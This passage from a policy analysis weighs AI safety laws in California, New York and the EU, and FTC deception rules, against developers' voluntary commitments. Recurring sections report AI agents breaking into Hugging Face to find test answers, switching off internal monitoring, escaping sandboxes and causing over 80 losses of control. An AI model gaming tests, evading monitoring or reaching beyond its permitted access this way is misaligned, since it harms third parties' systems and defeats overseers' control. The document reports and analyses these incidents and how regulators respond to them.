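Amodei does not seem to be relying on his example either. He also proposed legislation that would require outside testing of frontier models, let the government block risky training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning a company was trying to shape the rules to suit itself. A law that slowed every developer equally would help one that had already slowed down, but it would also remove the reason Kaplan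 gave in February for dropping the promise to pause.

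## What penalties do AI developers face in law?

A law can bind every developer at once, unlike Anthropic's promise to pause. By December 2026, California and the European Union had laws in force for the most powerful models, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Older laws against deceiving the public also cover some promises that no AI law mentions. The maximum fine for one violation of California's AI law is less than a large developer's revenue for half an hour, while the EU can take a model off its market.

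### California: write a plan and follow it

SB 53 lets a large developer choose most of the content of its safety framework. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it responds if the model could, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased model weights. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

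The developer must also publish a report by the day it releases a new or substantially changed model, summarizing its risk assessments and any outside testing. A delay like the 22 days between the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and its model card would now be unlawful for a model the law covers. Google called that release "experimental", but that would be a weaker excuse today because the law counts a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, unless they are given access mainly to develop or evaluate it.

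California's attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, misleads people about its risks or its compliance, or departs from its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Nobody else can sue for it, so a customer or rival who spots a breach can only report it. The law also doesn't specify how to count violations, so a developer that skipped the same promised test on three models might have committed one violation or three.

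California's SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its current safety framework, but doesn't forbid it from weakening the framework or removing promises. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.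 The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI had to report it.

The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymous yearly summaries, so the public may never learn who filed a report. In the basic rule, reporting can raise *p*, the chance of a formal penalty, while adding almost nothing to *R*, the informal loss.

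Employees who assess these risks can tell the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger. The developer may not punish them for doing so, and they can sue if it does.

### New York: similar duties, rising fines

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of California's law, including its thresholds for revenue and computing power. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

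The text published by the New York State Senate is stricter about incidents. A developer must report one within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that it has happened, so it cannot wait for an internal inquiry to remove all doubt. But New York uses California's narrow definition of an incident and also keeps the reports from the public.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators originally set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to bring the law closer to California's. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

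Under the Act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a new state office. This resembles a licence, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the Act gives the office no power to refuse one because a model is dangerous. A developer that never files faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The office's power to write further reporting rules may prove more important. It can also charge developers for its running costs.

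On 17 November, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the state's RAISE Act, and registration is already open, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has passed a similar law. A developer that broke its framework could therefore face claims in several states at once.

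### The European Union: from questions to withdrawal

The EU's AI Act imposes broader duties. Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Developers that follow the Code of Practice still set their own limits on acceptable risk, as they do in California, but the Commission can later require further protection.

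Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand information and test the model if the answers are inadequate. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The €15 million limit is the higher one only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

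Article 101 of the Act allows a fine only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It can also fine a developer for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model.

Developers that sign the Code of Practice have a ready-made way to show that they comply, and the AI Office planned to work particularly closely with them during the first year, according to EUbusiness. The code has no fines of its own, but under Article 101 the Commission must consider a developer's commitments under the code when setting a fine. A signatory that kept its commitments can presumably expect some leniency.

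Under Article 93 of the Act, if a developer under scrutiny offers to take particular safety measures, the Commission may also make that offer legally binding and close the matter.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that there is a dispute over whether these rules cover models still in testing. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude some of the most dangerous experiments. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, a developer could run a reckless test without breaching the Act as long as the model did not escape. No court has ruled on the question.

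### Dialogue before fines

The AI Office calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and it said before August that it would intensify them. Its formal powers are for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

Events since then have followed that plan. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on their summer hacking incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some went to leading developers and covered security, outside testing and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues, according to Mondaq's *The European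 Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices.

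Several news outlets called these requests an investigation, but Virkkunen said the Commission could still open investigations. By early December, the Commission had not announced any formal proceeding, corrective order or fine against the developer of a general-purpose model.

Regulators have good reasons to start with dialogue. Engineers are likely to explain their problems more openly to an official who isn't collecting evidence against them, and in Fehr and Rockenbach's experiment people cooperated most when the other side could have threatened a fine but chose not to. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. But customers don't learn about a problem that the AI Office settles privately, so the developer loses no goodwill.

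Campaigners want the AI Office to use its powers soon. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI predicted that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. Uuk describes an open letter that asks the EU to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and withdrawals where needed, and to check developers' claims independently.

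Two practical problems make a large fine less likely. The first is that the AI Office may have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030. The second is the risk of US retaliation. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". If the Commission expects a fine to provoke tariffs, it has a reason to impose a smaller one.

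A fine could also arrive late. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission's draft procedure would give it five years to impose a fine, and each of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The longer period helps investigators but weakens the threat. A developer that discounts the future by 20% a year would weigh a $600 million fine five years away the same as a fine of about $197 million today.

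### When a broken promise is a deception

A company can break the law by making a false claim about its safety practices, even if no law requires those practices. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. If a developer falsely tells customers that outside experts test every model before release, that claim may be deceptive.

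Statements about present practice are the easiest to challenge as deceptive. A developer that sincerely promises in January to run a test and changes its mind in June has broken a promise but has not necessarily deceived anyone. Vague assurances that a company takes safety seriously are hard to prove false. For a challenge to succeed, a business customer would also have to care about the test, which is doubtful if the customer buys the cheapest capable model regardless.

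The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It can order the company to stop, often through a settlement that lasts 20 years, and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. For example, Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order, about 9% of its previous year's revenue. Its shares still rose on the day the press reported the amount. Investors may have feared something worse, as parents in Haifa may have done before their day-care centres announced a fine for late pickup.

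In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry into possible breaches of consumer-protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. The FTC has not accused either company of deception.

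States have similar laws and can ask for money straight away. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and Bonta is using it against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, and orders requiring OpenAI to monitor AI agents and secure the test environments. The Associated Press reported that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users.

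The $2,500 penalty can multiply quickly because a court may count each misleading message as a violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, or $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 communications. If a court counted an AI developer's safety claims the same way, the total could far exceed the penalties available under SB 53. But a judge might treat one statement on a website as a single violation.

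Deception law has the side effect of letting developers reduce their legal exposure by promising less. A company with a detailed safety framework gives prosecutors many more statements to check than one that publishes a page of generalities, and a company that makes no promises cannot be penalized for breaking them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly correct this by requiring every large developer to publish a framework, although the developer can still keep it vague.

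### OpenAI's bargain with two attorneys general

OpenAI also accepted safety terms in exchange for permission to restructure. It began as a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to review its plan to reorganise its profit-making business and protect the charity's mission. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* describes how they wrote to OpenAI's board in September 2025, urging it to "amplify safety".

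Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, set out terms when she announced in October 2025 that she would not object to OpenAI's restructuring. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. A committee of the foundation can require safety measures or halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

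These terms carry no set fine. If OpenAI ignored them, the attorneys general could use their powers over charities to take it to court. But a committee of OpenAI's own parent organisation holds the power to stop a release, so the terms work only if the committee's members are willing to use that power. The terms also bind only OpenAI, because no other leading developer needed the same permission.

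### What the fines amount to

Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026 and has probably grown since, but the EU would base a fine on turnover in the previous financial year.

| Penalty | Maximum | Time a company with $20 billion a year takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
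| RAISE Act, each later violation | $3 million | 79 minutes |
| California's Unfair Competition Law, each violation | $2,500 | 4 seconds |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover, here $600 million | 11 days |

If this company released a model six weeks early by skipping promised tests, and this raised its revenue by 5% during those weeks, it would gain about $115 million. A California prosecutor would need to prove 115 violations, each fined at the maximum, to cancel that gain. The EU's maximum fine would outweigh the gain if the company believed it had at least a 19% chance of having to pay it. Both calculations leave out informal losses.

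### Prices and deterrents

Cooter's test distinguishes penalties that work like prices, rising with the harm done, from penalties meant to stop the conduct, which rise with intent and repetition.

| Regime | Is the amount tied to harm? | Does it rise with repetition or intent? | Can the regulator stop the conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Partly, by severity up to a low cap | Not expressly | Not under SB 53 itself |
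| RAISE Act | Partly, by severity up to a low cap | Yes, the cap triples after the first violation | The Act gives no power to halt a dangerous model |
| EU AI Act | Partly, by gravity, with a cap based on turnover | It requires intent or negligence and considers duration | Yes, it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| FTC deception cases | No | Yes, fines usually follow only if a company violates an order | Yes, it can order a deceptive practice to end |
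| California's Unfair Competition Law | No, though judges consider how serious the misconduct was | Yes, judges consider persistence and wilfulness | Yes, through a court order |
| OpenAI's restructuring terms | No fine | No fine | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt a release |

SB 53's penalty comes closest to a price for breaking the law, and the price is low. It is capped at $1 million, a thousandth of the property damage that the law treats as catastrophic, and a developer can pay it and carry on. But the procedure looks more like punishment, because a public prosecutor has to accuse the company of a violation and the money goes to the state. In the experiment by Kornhauser and colleagues, conscientious people became more reliable when a payment went to someone other than the victim. A successful case might therefore hurt a developer mainly through the publicity.

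The RAISE Act has one feature of a deterrent, a higher fine for repeat violations, but that fine is $3 million, far too little to change a decision about releasing a leading model. The original $30 million would have equalled about 13 hours of the example company's revenue, and might not have been enough either.

Deception law can deter if a court takes a broad view of what counts as a separate violation, or if a company defies an earlier order, but nobody can predict the size of the penalty. A developer deciding whether to skip a test cannot tell whether it risks $2,500 or $300 million, and an optimistic one may assume the lower figure.

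The EU's regime seems most likely to deter developers, mainly because the Commission can order a model off the market. If Europe brought in a fifth of the example company's revenue, three months off the European market could cost it up to $1 billion, more than the maximum fine. A developer also can't pay to keep selling the model, because the order requires it to stop. Continuing to sell it would be what Brewster calls a violation, which defies the system itself as well as breaking a rule. The Commission has not yet used this power, so developers have to guess how likely it is to do so.

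Congress is considering a similar power for the United States. In early December, the newsletter Transformer counted three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

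## Has the law weakened informal pressure on AI developers?

By early December 2026, no leading developer was known to have paid a fine for breaking an AI safety commitment. But critics, customers and companies knew that the penalties existed, and knowing this could by itself have changed how they treated a broken promise. California's SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, during which OpenAI faced two serious accusations, one over a model release and one over the attack on Hugging Face.

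If the law had displaced informal pressure, critics would report a suspected breach to the attorney general and do nothing more. Developers would answer criticism by saying that they complied with the law, and most people would accept that. Developers would also cut their safety promises back to the legal minimum. Once a company had paid a fine, its customers and staff would stop holding the breach against it.

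If the law had reinforced informal pressure, investigators would uncover facts that critics could not find alone, and court rulings would settle disputes that a company could otherwise prolong for years. Breaking the law would also embarrass a company more than breaking a promise, so recruits, rivals and customers would react more strongly.

When a company answers critics by saying "we comply", that is weak evidence that the law has displaced informal pressure, because companies gave similar answers before they were legally bound. Google told TIME in August 2025, before any American AI safety law applied to it, that it was fulfilling its public commitments. The evidence would be stronger if the answer now deflected criticism more effectively than it did before.

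### The first accusation under SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached "High" hacking ability but was treating it as if it had. The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that the company's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, requires at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law as well as its own commitment.

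OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It also repeated that the framework's wording was ambiguous and covered only models that could work alone for long periods. Indirect tests had not shown that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model lacked it. The Midas Project answered that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

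The law made the criticism sharper in some ways. Fortune could present the dispute as a possible first test of a new statute, with millions of dollars at stake, and could ask the attorney general's office to respond. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company chooses its own plan and may change it, as long as it follows the current version and is honest about it. By that reasoning, a breach of SB 53 should look worse than a breach of a strict rule written by someone else.

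But accusing OpenAI of breaking the law also gave it a specific claim to deny. Fortune updated its article the day it appeared, moving OpenAI's statement of compliance higher and changing the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim. A news organisation has to be more careful about accusing a company of breaking the law than about calling it careless.

The argument over wording would probably have happened even without the law, since OpenAI had set out its narrow reading in the safety report before anyone accused it of wrongdoing. But the law made the wording more important. Readers can judge a company by what they reasonably took its voluntary promise to mean, while a court has to apply the text, and an ambiguous text may favour the company that wrote it.

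California Attorney General Rob Bonta has not settled the question in public. His office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and he is not known to have brought a case over the model since. Such silence is normal for a prosecutor, but it means that ten months later, outsiders don't know whether his staff cleared OpenAI, ignored the complaint or are still examining it. ARI, an American advocacy group, had predicted something like this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Because SB 53 includes no systematic way to verify compliance, ARI expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

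Critics kept making the accusation while they waited. After the attack on Hugging Face, Johnston pointed out that OpenAI had defended itself in February by saying that its model could not work alone for long. The models in the attack had reportedly worked alone for days. "So where are the safeguards now," he asked in an interview for *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026). By insisting on a narrow reading, OpenAI had given its critics a precise standard to use against it five months later. This suggests that the law has not displaced informal pressure, at least among people who follow safety frameworks closely, though most customers have probably never heard of the dispute.

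### From the Hugging Face attack to a lawsuit

The second case was far more serious and involved many more people. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test of their hacking ability.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible |
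| 24–25 July | AI executives and safety experts publicly challenged OpenAI |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI published more details and named outside reviewers |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks |
| 21 August | OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 |
| 24 August | Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena |
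| 26 August | OpenAI and its outside reviewers published full reports |
| September | California opened a formal investigation |
| 20 September – 1 October | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models |
| End of September | California served a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sued OpenAI |

Peer pressure came first. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that executives at other AI companies were demanding a fuller account within three days of OpenAI's disclosure. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, said the company should "share far more details" so that others could learn from the incident.

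The following week, OpenAI (2026) updated its original announcement to say that it had deactivated the research model involved, and that its models had also used exposed passwords to enter accounts on other services. It had asked METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risks, to assess the models' behaviour independently. OpenAI had already promised a technical report, so some of this might have come out without the criticism. But it made these disclosures and arranged the assessment before the attorneys general wrote.

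SB 53 could hardly have replaced this informal pressure, because the law defines an incident so narrowly that OpenAI apparently had nothing to report to the state, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Even so, OpenAI is not reported to have defended itself by saying it had met its reporting duties.

Hugging Face, the injured company, reacted with surprising mildness. Its head, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work. OpenAI had not been fined or ordered to pay damages, so formal penalties taking the place of informal pressure can't explain Delangue's restraint. Hugging Face may have had more to gain from working with OpenAI than from cutting it off.

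### Why OpenAI paused

Several safety experts told Nolan in July that the models appeared to have reached "Critical" hacking ability. The Preparedness Framework says OpenAI will "halt further development" at that level until it has specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models met the definition. Johnston thought they did but conceded that the wording left room for dispute, because the flaws the models exploited might not have been severe enough.

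On 18 August OpenAI announced that a different model, Astra, might be Critical. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security, but OpenAI had accepted what it called "great cost and delays" in an area where its promise to halt was voluntary.

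OpenAI gave the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as its reasons for slowing down. It didn't mention the attorneys general, who had asked it on 3 August to stop tests like the one that went wrong. Their letter may still have mattered, but it can't have prompted OpenAI's first response. OpenAI says it suspended much of its riskier research computing immediately after the incident, about two weeks before the letter.

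Staff may have been a stronger influence. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the safety nonprofit Fathom, who thought OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. He was an outsider guessing at what employees would do, but if he was right, the threat of resignations still influenced OpenAI after SB 53 took effect.

The second pause is harder to interpret because OpenAI had legal as well as technical reasons to be careful. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. By then Alabama had issued a subpoena and California had opened its investigation. No law or court order required either pause.

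### What the attorneys general got from the critics

In their letter of 3 August, the attorneys general relied heavily on informal sources (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They cited reporting by Reuters and the BBC, Hugging Face's technical account and OpenAI's announcement. People familiar with OpenAI's practices had told Reuters that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from its tests, and the attorneys general repeated this as a warning sign the company had missed. They wrote that facts "already in the public record" suggested possible breaches of consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

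They asked OpenAI to preserve its records, stop that type of test until it could run one safely, and make sure nobody suffered for whistleblowing. The last request could strengthen informal pressure directly, because outsiders learn a lot from employees who speak up. All fifteen were Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, so officials in both parties distrusted OpenAI.

Bonta argues in his lawsuit that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by letting its agents enter other people's systems and by misleading the public. He also calls the unsafe testing a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. As news organisations have described it, the case doesn't depend on SB 53. The company's general assurances about safety have so far caused it more legal trouble than its formal framework has.

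The lawsuit also gave critics new evidence. OpenAI told the attorney general about more than 80 losses of control, a higher figure than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI counted these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Still, reporters and campaigners had been asking for months how often such incidents happened, and only a state investigation produced a number. This is the best evidence so far that the law has strengthened informal pressure, although nobody has measured whether the disclosure made customers or staff think worse of OpenAI.

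A trial could also settle who noticed the attack first. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's own alert on 19 July led it to discover the connection the next day, and that it then notified Hugging Face. This matters because OpenAI had assured the public that it watched such tests closely.

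OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, which may be a better defence than claiming to have complied with the law. In Iacobucci's model, a breach damages a company's reputation to the extent that it distinguishes the company from others. If customers believe that every developer loses control of its agents, they learn little about OpenAI in particular from 80 incidents. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems broke into places they should not have entered.

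### When disclosure becomes evidence

Lawsuits can also weaken informal pressure by making companies more secretive. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own report in October that agents inside OpenAI had managed to switch off monitoring, and its research report a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. He would have had less evidence against a developer that had published neither.

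The companies that disclosed the most in July were the easiest to criticise. KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly reported models escaping their controls, and pointed out that silence from Google DeepMind, xAI and others didn't mean nothing had happened there. If lawsuits mainly target companies that disclose breaches, rivals will learn not to disclose theirs. People would then judge breaches as harshly as before but hear about fewer of them.

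OpenAI published that research report while under subpoena, so it had not gone quiet by November. Bonta's office says the company has not answered detailed questions about the other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. Mandatory reporting would reduce the advantage of staying silent only if the public could read the reports, and California keeps them confidential.

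### What California could win

Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, its profit-making company. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that much in about ten minutes.

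The court could count violations in other ways. California says that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which recorded more than 17,000 separate actions. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the court counted each of more than 240,000 misleading communications as a violation. OpenAI has far more than 240,000 users, and a judge might decide that its safety assurances reached many of them.

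| If the court counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each incident OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action in the attack | 17,000 | $85 million |
| Each misleading communication, if there were as many as in the Johnson & Johnson case | 240,000 | $1.2 billion |

These figures are only illustrations. Judges can award less than the maximum, and the state has to prove each violation. The state has reserved the right to add up to 100 more defendants.

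The other remedies probably matter more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, a remedy known as disgorgement. Unlike a fixed penalty, disgorgement would rise with the company's gain. That gain would be hard to trace, because the model mainly responsible for the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. California would have to show that careless testing helped OpenAI earn more from other products, for example by getting them to market sooner.

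An injunction, a court order requiring a company to change its practices, would avoid that difficulty. OpenAI has already tightened its monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It could currently cut back whenever a competitor pulled ahead, but a court order would remove that option. An order that delayed a release by six weeks could also cost the $20 billion company in the earlier example about $115 million, nearly 290 times the $400,000 penalty.

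The public is also less likely to mistake an injunction for a price, since OpenAI couldn't pay to go on as before. A quick settlement with a modest payment and no admission could have the opposite effect. Customers might conclude that the matter was closed, and the public would learn little more about the 80 incidents.

### Do enforceable promises become weaker promises?

The law could weaken informal pressure by giving companies a reason to promise less, even if critics don't let up. Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project, makes this argument about Anthropic. The company endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying the bill would formalise existing practice and make developers "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties". Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Its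 Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained its more detailed promises, stayed voluntary.

Gallagher describes the legal document as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says the document explains its approach to safeguards and reflects practices it has followed for years. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can explain its approach without committing to a particular action at a particular level of risk.

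OpenAI made a similar division on 28 May 2026. In its new *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says the document is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. SB 53 now obliges the company to follow this framework. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it and includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", according to the announcement of the change (OpenAI, 2026).

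The division makes an accusation like the one in February harder to bring. The Midas Project's legal argument assumed that SB 53 enforced the Preparedness Framework. By July, when experts accused OpenAI of crossing the framework's highest threshold, Nolan was describing the same document as a voluntary commitment, not a legal requirement. The law may still treat a false claim to follow a voluntary framework as deceptive, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the claim misled people, which is harder than proving that the company missed a step in its binding plan.

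Fear of SB 53's fines seems too weak a motive for developers to leave promises out of their legal frameworks. Suppose a promise to pause development would earn a developer $5 million in trust, and the developer sees a 20% chance of having to break it. If a breach would lose it $15 million in goodwill, the expected loss is $3 million and the promise is worth making. Adding a $1 million fine that is certain to follow a breach raises the expected loss only to $3.2 million, so the promise is still worth making. But if the embarrassment of breaking the law doubles the loss of goodwill to $30 million, the expected loss rises to $6.2 million. That is more than the promise would earn, so the developer leaves it out of its legal framework.

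In this example, the law reinforces informal pressure by making a breach more shameful, and the company responds by promising less. An observer who looked only at reactions to breaches would think that the law had strengthened informal pressure, while one who looked only at the promises would think the opposite.

The explanation may also be more ordinary. SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten subjects, and the EU has its own list, so a document written for regulators is convenient. OpenAI uses its new framework for both. A company's lawyers may also fear private lawsuits or deception claims more than the fine in SB 53.

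The law does not explain every weakened promise either. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pledge to pause from its voluntary policy, which SB 53 was not enforcing. It had moved its binding commitments into a separate document two months earlier. That should have reduced the legal risk of keeping the pledge, so legal risk was probably not the main reason for dropping it.

Developers have also kept making promises that no law requires. NPR reports that after the summer's incidents, major AI companies signed a new nonbinding agreement on responsible development, organised by the White House. OpenAI said in August that it would extend the Preparedness Framework to cover more of the training process. A company that had decided to promise only the legal minimum would do neither, though vague promises are easy to make.

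The legal minimum also came from the companies' own promises. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the American laws that passed were modest and mirrored industry practice, while more ambitious bills failed. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 shortly before it passed, according to *SB 53 might actually pass*, from the newsletter Transformer. The article still predicts that the law will help in court, because published safety policies could show judges and juries what counts as reasonable care. Less detailed policies would be less useful for this.

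Gallagher thinks audits alone would not solve the problem, since an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed a framework written to be easy to follow. She points to American accounting, where standards are written by an expert body overseen by a federal regulator rather than by companies. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, has defended SB 53's flexibility, arguing that the technology changes too quickly for officials to define the best standards. An expert body could partly answer his objection by revising its standards more often than a legislature can. It would also remove the temptation to promise less, because a developer could no longer reduce its duties by editing its own framework.

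### Asking for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI urged California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* a year earlier, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had asked Governor Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state law (Lehane, 2025).

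OpenAI may have learned from the attack, or it may have wanted its rivals to bear the same burdens. Its request also shifted part of the discussion from what OpenAI had done to what the law should require. That looks a little like displacement, but many of the company's critics wanted the same change, and OpenAI still received a subpoena three days after making the request.

### Signing the EU's code or refusing it

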